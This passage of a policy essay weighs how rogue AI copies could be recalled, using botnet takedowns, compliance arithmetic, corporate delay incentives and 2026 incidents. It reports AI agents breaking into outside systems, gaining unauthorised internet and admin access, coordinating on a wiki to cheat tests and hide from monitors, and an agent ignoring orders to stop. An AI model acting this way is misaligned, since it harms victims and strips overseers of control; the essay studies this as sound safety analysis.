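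The most obvious use of an early warning is to prevent a mistake about who is responsible. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company, a warning could persuade Beijing that the American government was not attacking it. Bessent similarly said on 10 November that the US-China dialogue was meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

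Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for alerts. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country was a likely reason to send one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

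Chan's threshold would be too high for an early recall, because a copy that spread quietly would not reach it. Triolo's threshold would catch a spreading copy sooner but produce many more alerts, most of them about incidents a company had already contained.

If Washington told Beijing that a copy of a leading American model was running in a particular Chinese data centre, it would be telling a rival where to find the model's weights. American officials might therefore hesitate to send the warning, especially if they thought they could disable the copy secretly. Triolo said the channel's survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

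Later news has added promises but few details. Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. After the meeting, Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ reported that he did not explain what these would be or when they would apply. China's summary promised more cooperation on AI (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

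Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that a human must be involved in any major military action. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The agreement would not help with a recall anyway, because it concerns weapons that governments control. During the trip, Trump also repeated his opposition to global regulation of AI. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

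The channel could speed up detection and attribution between the two countries with the most advanced AI industries. It does not oblige either country to shut anything down, and does not cover copies in Russia or any other third country. China could receive a prompt and accurate warning about a copy on a server in Shenzhen and still decide to leave it running.

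## What botnet takedowns show about coordination

A botnet is a network of computers that one operator controls without their owners' knowledge. Police, courts and companies have tried for years to disable botnets in joint operations called takedowns. These are the closest precedent for a recall, because many parties have to stop unwanted software on machines in many countries. A takedown can cut infected computers off from the operator's instructions, and it can also delete the software from them. Most takedowns have been much better at cutting computers off than at deleting the software.

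### Conficker

Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft had fixed the Windows flaw it exploited, and infected at least five million computers, many of which did not have the fix installed. Each infected computer generated a list of 250 web addresses a day and checked them for new instructions. Defenders had to block all 250 every day, because the operator could reach the computers by registering just one.

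Microsoft, security researchers and the registries that run domains such as .com formed a working group to do this in early 2009. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history based on interviews with 15 members, the group set up its mailing list on 28 January. By 12 February it had registered every address for the next ten days. It had no legal power to compel anyone and relied on the registries' consent. ICANN, which coordinates internet names worldwide, waived its fees, and China's registry agreed quickly to block addresses ending in .cn.

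The operator adapted just as quickly. Four days after the group announced itself, a version appeared that could update without contacting a web address. The next version generated 50,000 addresses a day under more than 100 top-level domains, most of them national, and the group had less than three weeks to win over the registries. If the group could block each address with 99.99% reliability, it would have a 97.5% chance of blocking all of them on a given day with 250 addresses, but a chance below 1% with 50,000. Each missed address would do less damage, because each computer tried only 500 of the 50,000, so about 1% of the computers would try any given address.

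The vast majority of national registries cooperated, though a few said that their countries' rules forbade it. On 1 April, when the longer lists came into use, the group blocked every address. But this did not close a second channel, which let infected computers update one another directly, and a week later the operator used it to send out fake antivirus software.

The group mostly kept the operator from controlling the botnet, but its members described their attempt to clean the computers in terms such as "absolute failure". *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used nearly six years of records to measure how fast 62 countries removed the worm. Almost a million machines were still infected, and national centres set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference. The researchers suggest that some internet providers may have thought a neutralised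 botnet wasn't enough of a threat to justify the work.

If the number of infected computers fell from five million in late 2009 to one million in September 2014, owners and companies were removing about 28% of infections a year, or 0.09% a day. This estimate is rough because the two counts used different methods. To hold steady a population of rogue copies that doubles every 30 days, defenders would need to remove 2.3% a day, which is about 25 times faster.

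### GameOver Zeus and Emotet

GameOver Zeus, which stole bank passwords and delivered ransomware, had no central server for police to seize because its infected computers passed instructions to one another. In January 2013 security researchers captured almost the whole network, but they missed a backup channel, and the operators regained control within about two weeks.

About seventeen months later, the FBI, police from about a dozen countries and several security companies tried again. American court orders let them redirect infected computers to a server they controlled. The FBI estimated that the botnet had between 500,000 and a million computers, and by mid-July prosecutors reported that it had shrunk by 31%. The United States charged the alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, but he stayed in Russia, out of its reach. A new version of the malware appeared within about six weeks. Asghari and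 colleagues called the operation "more a tug of war between attackers and defenders" than a definitive takedown.

Emotet, which criminals used to install ransomware and other malware, depended on servers that police could seize. Authorities in eight countries seized them in January 2021, according to Eurojust and Europol's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Schneier's *Police Have Disrupted the Emotet Botnet* (2021) quotes a news report that the operation took more than two years to prepare.

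Police used Emotet's own update system to cut infected computers off from the botnet's operators. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* explains that officers outside the United States replaced the malware on servers in their jurisdictions with a file they had written. Infected computers then downloaded the file as a routine update. German police had also set the file to uninstall Emotet that April, but it did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed.

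Investigators had identified about 1.6 million infected computers worldwide, more than 45,000 of them in the United States. The FBI had a warrant for its part of the investigation, but the police who controlled the servers did not need a separate operation in every country with infected computers. A few willing countries could reach all the computers that checked for updates.

One participant in the takedown said that police had taken the operators' backups and that recovery would be "very hard", according to ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*. But Emotet returned that November, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing new copies of it. TrickBot had itself survived a takedown attempt the year before. The police had disabled the old network but had not caught everyone who could build another, and those people still had criminal partners.

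### PlugX and Rule 41

PlugX is spying software that can spread on USB drives. American prosecutors say the Chinese government paid the hackers who developed the version that France and the FBI later removed. Its operators seemed to have abandoned many of the infected computers. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia paid $7 to take over an internet address that those computers still contacted for instructions, according to its researchers' presentation, *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024). Over six months Sekoia saw connections from 2.5 million addresses in more than 170 countries, but from only 90,000 to 100,000 on any one day. The larger number probably overstates how many computers were infected, because one computer can appear under many addresses.

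PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, which Sekoia could now send. Because sending it would alter computers in other countries, the company left the decision to each government. Within a week, it built a website where officials could choose which networks in their country to clean. Even so, ten months passed between the discovery of the control server in September 2023 and the start of the French-led removals in July 2024.

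Of the 34 countries that asked for data on infected networks, 22 expressed interest in removing the malware and ten did so, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. The campaign sent 59,475 deletion commands to 5,539 addresses. It mainly used a simple command that did not clean infected USB drives, because doing so would have required running more intrusive code on people's computers. Those drives could therefore infect a computer again, much as a rogue copy could be restarted from a stored weights file.

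Governments had a tested tool that did little harm and needed almost no work from them, yet fewer than half of those interested used it. This suggests that making a takedown easy and low-risk isn't enough to secure cooperation. Legal difficulties may explain the low uptake. Governments may also have seen an abandoned botnet as unimportant, in which case they might respond better to a dangerous rogue AI.

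In the United States, the FBI tested the command and confirmed that it did not affect the computers' legitimate functions. A federal court in Pennsylvania then issued nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025. The FBI used them to delete PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*.

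One court could authorise removals across the country because of a 2016 change to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. Before then, a judge could generally approve a search only within the court's own district, one of 94 in the country. For a botnet spread across many districts, investigators might have needed dozens of identical warrants. The amended rule lets a judge approve remote searches outside the district if a suspect has used technology to hide where the computer is, or if investigators are looking into the hacking of computers in at least five districts.

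The amendment made it much easier to act across the United States, but it gives American judges no authority abroad, so French, German or Chinese officials must decide whether to clean computers in their own countries. The amendment also fits some rogue copies better than others. A copy on hijacked computers in five districts would resemble a botnet, but a copy that rented its server would not have hacked it. An ordinary warrant served on the cloud company might work against a rented server, and the company could close the account without a warrant.

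### Operation Endgame

Operation Endgame, a European-led campaign against malware that gives criminals their first access to a computer, has been running since 2022. Its organisers strike repeatedly, which is probably more realistic than relying on a single operation. In the first large round, in May 2024, police arrested four people, took down more than 100 servers and seized over 2,000 internet domains (Fortune, 2024). A year later they took down about 300 more servers. According to Securing Industry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware*, this second round was partly aimed at groups that had re-emerged after the first.

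Police targeted DanaBot and other malware in May 2025. By November DanaBot had resurfaced and police were moving against three other kinds of malware, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*. In June 2026 authorities from eight countries disabled 326 servers and 142 domains used by three more kinds, Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) reports. They also cleaned nearly 15,000 hacked websites that one group had used to spread its malware, according to Hackread's *Operation Endgame Disrupts SocGholish Malware Infrastructure*.

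The courts and police forces involved could act together because they had shared information for years and had planned each week of action in advance. Those counts of servers and domains measure how much the police did, not how much crime they prevented. The return of DanaBot suggests that some disruption lasts only months. Still, a criminal group that has to rebuild every year can do less harm than one left alone.

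### What made cooperation work

Cooperation was easiest when the participants had a common enemy. Conficker infected computers in nearly every country and was not known to serve any government's interests, so Chinese and American organisations could both oppose it. All the countries that carried out the June 2026 round of Endgame were in Western Europe or North America. Governments might unite against a rogue copy that attacked everyone, but some might protect one that attacked only their rivals.

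The takedowns also did little collateral damage. The Conficker group occasionally shut down a legitimate website by mistake but restored it promptly. On 2 March the security firm Sophos reported that the worm's list of addresses for 13 March included one belonging to Southwest Airlines. Traffic from millions of infected computers might have overwhelmed the site. The day after the report, Southwest redirected that traffic to one of the group's servers. None of the organisers had to ask a government to close a cloud region or a hospital, so we can learn little from these cases about whether a government would agree.

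Emotet and PlugX each had a control point that police or researchers could take over, and the infected computers then completed the takedown by obeying the commands they received. Conficker had thousands of possible control points, but three companies managed the .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz domains, so the group fighting it could start without persuading many separate firms.

Those companies could also share the work and the cost. Before Conficker, the security firm FireEye had tried much the same method against Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam. FireEye registered the addresses that infected computers would contact, and kept the operators out for about two weeks until it could no longer afford to continue. Even the much larger Conficker group depended on volunteers, many of whom had other full-time jobs. The Rendon Group found that burnout was a serious problem and that some national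 registries eventually stopped helping.

### How rogue AI copies would differ

Police could not end a rogue AI's activity by arresting its operator, because it would not have one. A reward or the threat of prison would not deter it either, as publicity may have deterred Conficker's author. But the absence of an operator could also make a shutdown more lasting. Emotet returned because people were free to rebuild it, whereas a rogue system with no surviving copies or stored weights could not rebuild itself, so someone would have to train or release another.

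Rogue AI copies might also have no control point to seize. A botnet's computers wait for instructions, so defenders can disable them by taking over the source of those instructions. A copy that carries its own weights can decide what to do next without contacting anyone. In METR's threat model, such copies are spread across hidden clusters. The exception is a program that relies on a company's model, because the company can close the program's account.

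Rogue copies could adapt faster than botnets. Conficker's author had to notice what the defenders were doing, write new software and distribute it. Each rogue copy might be able to change its own methods during the operation, even if it had lost contact with the others. The Conficker group worried that the author was reading its main mailing list, which had at least 300 subscribers by March. A recall would need many more participants, and a capable AI could exploit any leak.

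The biggest advantage defenders have against rogue AI copies, compared with botnets, is the hardware the copies need. Conficker could run unnoticed on almost any unpatched Windows computer, and it was designed to use little of the machine's capacity. As long as capable models remain too large for ordinary computers, investigators could start with the companies that own data-centre chips instead of contacting millions of households.

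The time needed to prepare a takedown may favour rogue copies. Investigators worked on Emotet for two years, and PlugX's operators had already abandoned the botnet when Sekoia took over their address. A few weeks' delay would not have made either operation fail. If rogue copies doubled every three days, most preparation would have to be complete before they escaped.

### The least willing jurisdiction

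Suppose copies are running in twenty jurisdictions with no shared control point, and officials in each must order the shutdown of the copies there. If each jurisdiction complies with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that all twenty comply is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Raising each probability to 0.99 increases that chance to 82%. For a 90% chance that all twenty comply, each probability would have to be about 0.995.

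Real governments don't decide independently. The same clear evidence might persuade all of them, and some would wait to see what the United States or China did. If all twenty always made the same decision, the chance of full compliance would be 95%. Compliance by some could also make others less likely to comply. A state might find a copy more valuable if every other state had deleted theirs, or a host might gain customers when its competitors closed their accounts. If exactly one jurisdiction refused each time, chosen at random, each would still comply 95% of the time, but all twenty would never comply together.

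Correlation between jurisdictions' decisions matters less when each one is very likely to comply. If each of 20 jurisdictions has a 1% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is at most 20%, however their decisions are related, so full compliance is at least 80% likely.

Assuming that the jurisdictions are equally willing may be a bigger mistake. If nineteen comply with probability 0.99 and one with probability 0.2, the average is still about 0.95, but the chance that all comply falls to 17%.

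| Compliance in twenty jurisdictions | Chance that all comply |
|---|---|
| Each 0.95, independent | 36% |
| Each 0.99, independent | 82% |
| Nineteen at 0.99 and one at 0.2, independent | 17% |
| Each 0.95, all always decide alike | 95% |
| Each 0.95, exactly one always refuses | 0% |

Persuading the reluctant jurisdiction would help far more than making the other nineteen slightly more reliable. If its probability of complying rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the chance of full compliance would rise from 17% to 66%. Rogue copies that could choose where to run would tend to move to the jurisdiction least likely to stop them, so an average across all countries would overstate the chance of stopping them.

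Past takedowns do not show whether 0.95 is realistic. Most registries helped against Conficker, but only ten of the 22 governments interested in removing PlugX went through with it. The figure would depend on the threat and the cost. A jurisdiction that complied with a request to delete an abandoned program might still refuse to close a data centre.

### When a partial recall is enough

Shutting down only some rogue copies might be enough if the survivors could do little harm. Members of the Conficker Working Group considered their effort largely successful even though millions of computers remained infected, because those computers had lost contact with the botnet's operator. Rogue copies with their own weights need no operator, so the survivors would have to lack something else, such as money or a network connection, to be limited in the same way.

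The number of survivors also matters. Suppose 100 copies each have an independent 1% chance of causing a major disaster within a year. The chance of at least one disaster is 63%. Removing 95 copies reduces it to about 5%, so a partial recall is well worth doing. But if each copy is capable enough to have a 50% chance of causing a disaster, the five survivors still leave a 97% chance of at least one. Only removing nearly every copy would then make much difference.

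Those calculations assume that the survivors don't replicate. If they doubled every 30 days, five copies would become 100 again in a little over four months. The large rounds of Operation Endgame have been six to twelve months apart, so even copies spreading this slowly could recover between takedowns spaced that far apart. Companies and governments would have to keep removing copies after the first operation ended, as the Conficker group kept blocking addresses.

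One jurisdiction's refusal to cooperate matters less if few copies can run there. About 15 countries had more than 80% of PlugX infections, according to Security Affairs' *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts*. Cooperation from those countries could have removed most of the infections even if more than 150 others did nothing. Copies of large AI models might be even more concentrated, because few countries have many suitable chips. A recall could therefore succeed without the cooperation of a country that has only a handful of AI servers, if other countries kept removing copies that spread from it. It would be much less likely to succeed without the United States or China.

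## Why companies and governments delay

A delay of a few weeks could make a recall of fast-spreading rogue copies fail, though it would not have saved Emotet's operators. People at a developer or hosting company would have to act first, then perhaps people in government, and all of them have reasons to wait. The AI incidents of 2026 give some idea of how strong those reasons are. Several companies' AI systems broke into other people's computers that year, and the victims sometimes heard about it months later. But the same companies also stopped important work of their own without anyone ordering them to.

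### Reasons to wait

A company that switches off a popular model loses income immediately, and some customers may move to a rival for good. A model that earns $36.5 billion a year brings in $100 million a day. Stopping the training of an unreleased model costs much less, because no customer is using it yet.

Companies also worry about liability. In August 2026 Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A company may avoid such attention by saying nothing, but it would be hard to defend in court if it knew its system was doing harm and left it running. Fear of liability therefore gives companies a reason to stop the system quickly and say little about it, and concern for reputation has much the same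 effect.

A developer can shut down an AI system on its own computers without first disclosing the problem. If rogue copies are on other people's computers, the developer has to tell the hosts what to look for, so any delay in disclosure also delays the shutdown.

A company loses more by pausing if its rivals keep working. Suppose that when either of two companies pauses, it loses 2 but reduces a shared danger by an amount worth 3 to each of them. If both pause, each gains 4 (3 + 3 − 2). If only one pauses, it also loses ground worth 4 to its rival, so it loses 3 overall (3 − 2 − 4) and its rival gains 7 (3 + 4). Each company does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause to none.

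In *Rogue AI is already here*, David Krueger (2026), an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, accuses Anthropic of reasoning that "everyone else is doing it" when it dropped a commitment not to release systems that might cause catastrophic harm. He thinks this is no excuse. He may be right, but such reasoning can still influence what a company does.

Officials have their own careers to consider. Everyone can see who ordered a needless shutdown, while many people share the blame for a disaster that nobody prevented. Let S be the blame an official would get for a needless shutdown and D the blame for failing to stop a real threat. An official who cared only about blame would order a shutdown when

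p × D > (1 − p) × S

where p is again the chance that the threat is real. If D is ten times S, p must be above 1/11, or about 9%. In the earlier example of a $50 billion shutdown, acting was worthwhile for the world as a whole at 0.56%. If the possible disaster were ten times worse, that figure would fall to 0.056%, but the official's threshold might hardly change, because a person can lose a career only once.

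These incentives matter less when the person who can shut an AI down also suffers the harm. Krueger describes how Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, saw her AI agent deleting her emails in bulk. It ignored her instructions to stop, so she shut it down. The emails were her own, and she had no revenue to protect and nobody to consult.

### The incidents of 2026

| Incident | Began | Company knew | Disclosed | Company's response |
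|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | April | By 30 July | 30 July | Paused some testing and training |
| Google's breach | May | By September | September, after a press report | Confirmed the breach |
| OpenAI agents use a German wiki as a message board | By June | Weeks before disclosure, according to employees | September, after a press report | Apparently stopped the agents |
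| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September, to the government | Promised faster notice in future |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July, five days after the victim's own disclosure | Stopped the test, then the model |

These incidents are useful evidence about delay, whether in detecting what a company's system has done or in disclosing it. None involved a self-sustaining rogue copy, however. OpenAI's agents, for example, ran commands on Hugging Face's machines, but the models stayed on computers that OpenAI could control.

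The Hugging Face attack is mainly a case of late detection. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the behaviour to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using Artifactory this way and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Responders linked the activity to a test of the models' hacking ability, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later.

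A simpler explanation for that advice than a fear of false alarms, though that could also be the reason, is that the staff had found an apparently harmless cause, since the test was supposed to make agents hack things. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise how significant the message board was.

OpenAI also restarted too soon. The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed on 4 July, and the next day investigators found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents had reached the internet again by 8 July. The pressure to resume work seems to have mattered at least as much as any reluctance to stop.

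OpenAI moved quickly once it had evidence that its agents were involved. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face about stolen passwords and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. It stopped the test that day and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 29 July, six days later, they shut down one last version that the earlier effort had missed. The search took this long even though OpenAI had full access to its own computers and needed no one's consent.

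In the Medicare case, both kinds of delay were long. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts that a minister released in November to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, the company emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

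The Australian government then added its own delays. Staff did not notice the email until the next afternoon, about 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it was sent. The messages show officials worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patient records, but the weakness the agent had used was still there when Services Australia checked in September. OpenAI had known about the weakness for at least four weeks before the agency responsible for fixing it found out.

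Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney in October. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). That suggests OpenAI had been waiting for a fuller picture. A careful company might delay for this reason even if it had nothing to hide, and the victim would lose just as much time.

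The German case is the best evidence that a company can stop its agents quickly but still be slow to disclose the problem. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents spent about two months on DseWiki, a little-used site about programming. They made more than 15,000 edits, sharing tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent told the others where to find a backup.

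The activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site. Independent researchers inferred that OpenAI staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. OpenAI confirmed the incident only in September, after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so, which does not fully answer the claim about executives. It also argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents.

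Nolan notes that no American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. European law may have required it, since developers of the riskiest models have 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most severe ones. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

The intervals for Anthropic and Google are harder to interpret. Each company made its disclosure months after its first breach, but those months include both the time it took to notice and any time it spent deciding what to say. A broader count by Manifold Security, an AI security company, has the same problem. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026), Manifold listed 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents did harm that their operators had not intended. The median time from the first action to disclosure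 was 70 days. The list excludes undisclosed incidents, so the true median could be longer.

### When companies and governments did stop

Companies often paused work after these incidents, which is not what one would expect from the refusal argument. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller-scale training and tests.

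A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

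Anthropic said on 31 August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

OpenAI paused twice without an agreement that its rivals would do the same, which is evidence against the idea that competition makes stopping impossible. The strongest example is its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because it gave up sales it had expected within weeks. Disclosure also seems to have improved. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

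The two OpenAI pauses were short and came when the company was under intense public scrutiny. They may also have served its own interests, since another break-in would have brought more investigations. They still suggest that companies will stop when continuing looks worse for them than stopping, and publicity can make it look worse. A recall of copies that had done no visible harm would not have this public pressure behind it.

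Each company was also stopping its own systems, so it knew where they ran and had authority over the people who could switch them off. No customer lost a service already in use. OpenAI says it will slow or stop systems it cannot adequately safeguard, and the pauses make that promise more believable. But they provide no evidence about whether a hosting company would shut down paying customers to stop another firm's model, or whether a developer would ask it to.

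The companies could also decide for themselves when it was safe to restart. In October METR and Redwood Research reported flaws they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. Krueger told Nolan that such groups have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI because they depend on it for access. If he is right, outside reviewers may be too lenient to stop a company from restarting too early.

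Officials also accepted a very visible shutdown recently. After a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November, they took the online services for state pensions and several benefits offline as a precaution. Some services were down for more than 48 hours, and the department assigned 600 extra staff to its telephone lines. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the attackers had used AI tools and that the government had followed "a well-rehearsed plan", according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*.

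This case did not involve a rogue AI, and the decision was easier than most recalls would be because the attack was already apparent, the government owned the systems, and people kept receiving their regular payments. Still, the officials acted before they knew exactly how bad the attack was. Rehearsal may have spared them from justifying a new and drastic step during a crisis.

### Two exercises

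Officials have not yet had to decide whether to recall rogue copies, but some have practised similar decisions. In October 2025 RAND published the results of its "Robot Insurgency" exercise, in which a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Smith and colleagues ran the exercise four times, each as a two-hour simulated National Security Council meeting with two turns. In the first turn, players did not know who was behind the attack. In the second, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

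The players' advice about China depended on who they thought was behind the attack. They regarded a Chinese attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists or a rogue AI, they wanted China's cooperation, which they thought would be very difficult to seek while mobilising against China.

It made sense to delay diplomatic and military decisions until the attacker was known, because a mistake could start a war. There was much less reason to delay isolating data centres that might be infected, because the players thought that was worth doing whoever had attacked. A government that treats these as one decision may leave the copies running while it argues about whether China was responsible.

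Once they knew they were facing a rogue AI, all four groups wanted to strike back but were unsure how. They discussed options ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic-pulse weapons. In every run, at least some players also wanted to keep developing AI for cyberdefence. A government that agreed would have to exempt some AI systems from a shutdown and decide which ones it could trust.

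Players in another exercise did order a shutdown. The exercise, held in Washington, used the scenario from *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of very rapid AI progress. According to one participant, the AI went rogue so obviously that the players agreed to unplug all the servers internationally. Securing everything took them a few months. By then a highly capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone. They had also switched off the other AI systems that might have helped them fight it.

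In that account, the players were willing to act, but the shutdown still came too late. The outcome depended on assumptions about how well the AI could hide and on the players' opinion of what it would do next. Different assumptions could have let them win. This is one person's recollection, so it is better evidence of how informed people imagine such a crisis than of how one would go.

Role-play is good at revealing what decision-makers would want to know and which of their plans conflict, but much worse at predicting whether they would refuse a shutdown, because no player loses money, votes or a job. RAND's designers had also decided that a week would pass before the government identified the attacker, so the exercise could not measure how long that would take. The exercise was part of a series about advanced AI, which gave players a reason to suspect an AI from the start.

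The number of runs is also small. All four RAND groups would have ordered a full shutdown about one time in twenty even if each had only a 47% chance of doing so (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The groups were not typical of a real council, since only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

### What delay costs

If rogue copies double every week, a four-week delay would multiply their number by sixteen, turning 20 copies into 320. More generally, a delay of t days multiplies the number of copies by 2^(t/7), as long as they can find the money and chips to keep growing.

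Suppose a rogue AI copy had escaped on the day of the Medicare breach, the number of copies had doubled every week, and people had taken as long to respond as they did to the breach.

| Stage | Length | Growth at weekly doubling |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | 210-fold |
| From the record to the email | At least 29 days | 18-fold |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | 2.4-fold |

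The growth during each stage multiplies, so the number of copies increases about 9,000-fold in total. Saving a week at any stage would halve the final number. Faster detection might require new monitoring tools, but OpenAI could have sent its email weeks earlier with the tools it already had, so late disclosure is probably the easiest delay to remove.

Real copies would run out of resources long before they had multiplied 9,000-fold. Twenty copies would become about 180,000, and at eight data-centre chips each, they would need about 1.4 million chips. At $1 an hour per chip, each copy would cost $1,344 a week to run. If the copies could steal only $100,000 a week in total, they could pay for about 74 copies, a number they would reach in 13 days. If they had unlimited money but only 1,000 suitable servers were available, growth would stop after about 40 days. Further delay would then add no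 copies, but it would give the existing ones longer to do damage and store their weights in new places.

A short delay can still be the right choice. Suppose the number of copies doubles every week, the cost of a recall rises in proportion, and a one-week investigation would settle whether the threat is real. Acting now costs C. Waiting costs 2C if the threat is real and nothing if it isn't, so if p is the probability that the threat is real, the expected cost of waiting is 2pC. Waiting is cheaper when p is below 50%. If the investigation takes four weeks, the expected cost is 16pC, and waiting is cheaper only when p is below about 6%. Both thresholds should be lower in practice, because the copies may do harm during the investigation or spread so far that no recall is possible.

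By the same calculation, the board's request for 24 hours in Newman's story looks reasonable unless the board is already about 91% sure of the danger, because the number of copies grows by only about 10% in a day. But this holds only if the day's investigation settles the matter. If the evidence is still unclear the next morning, the same reasoning supports waiting another day. A board could make 28 such decisions in a row, each defensible, and then face sixteen times as many copies.

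## Legal powers and plans made in advance

Anyone deciding on a shutdown during a crisis can find reasons to delay. Laws and plans written beforehand can remove some of those reasons by settling who gives the order, what evidence is enough and who pays for the damage. They should help most with procedural failure, where people want a shutdown but nobody has the authority to order it.

Legal powers and plans made in advance might also change the incentives of an official who worries about blame. In the earlier example, the official would act only if the chance of a real threat was above about 9%, because a missed disaster would bring ten times as much blame as a needless shutdown. If following an agreed plan halved the blame for a false alarm, the threshold would fall to about 5%.

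In 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain proposed kill switch powers. The European Union already had a law that lets officials recall an AI model, although "recall" has a narrower meaning in that law.

### The American bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would cover only the largest AI companies. To be covered, a company would have to operate an AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, and offer it to others through a hosted or similar service. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous calendar year. The secretary of homeland security could revise these definitions every year.

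Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut down the whole system. The secretary would also consider milder steps, such as slowing a model or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version.

The secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident counts if an AI system's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Even without damage, it counts if the system resists a lawful shutdown, hides its actions from monitors or pursues a goal that nobody intended. One example in the bill is a system that gains unauthorised access to its own weights. The secretary could therefore issue an order before any copy had left the developer's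 machines.

However, the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, so OpenAI could have argued that the attack was exempt. The government could have replied that a test stops being structured once the agents are inside another company's computers. The bill's sponsors clearly wanted to cover such cases, because *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) names the Hugging Face attack as one of two incidents whose problems the bill addresses.

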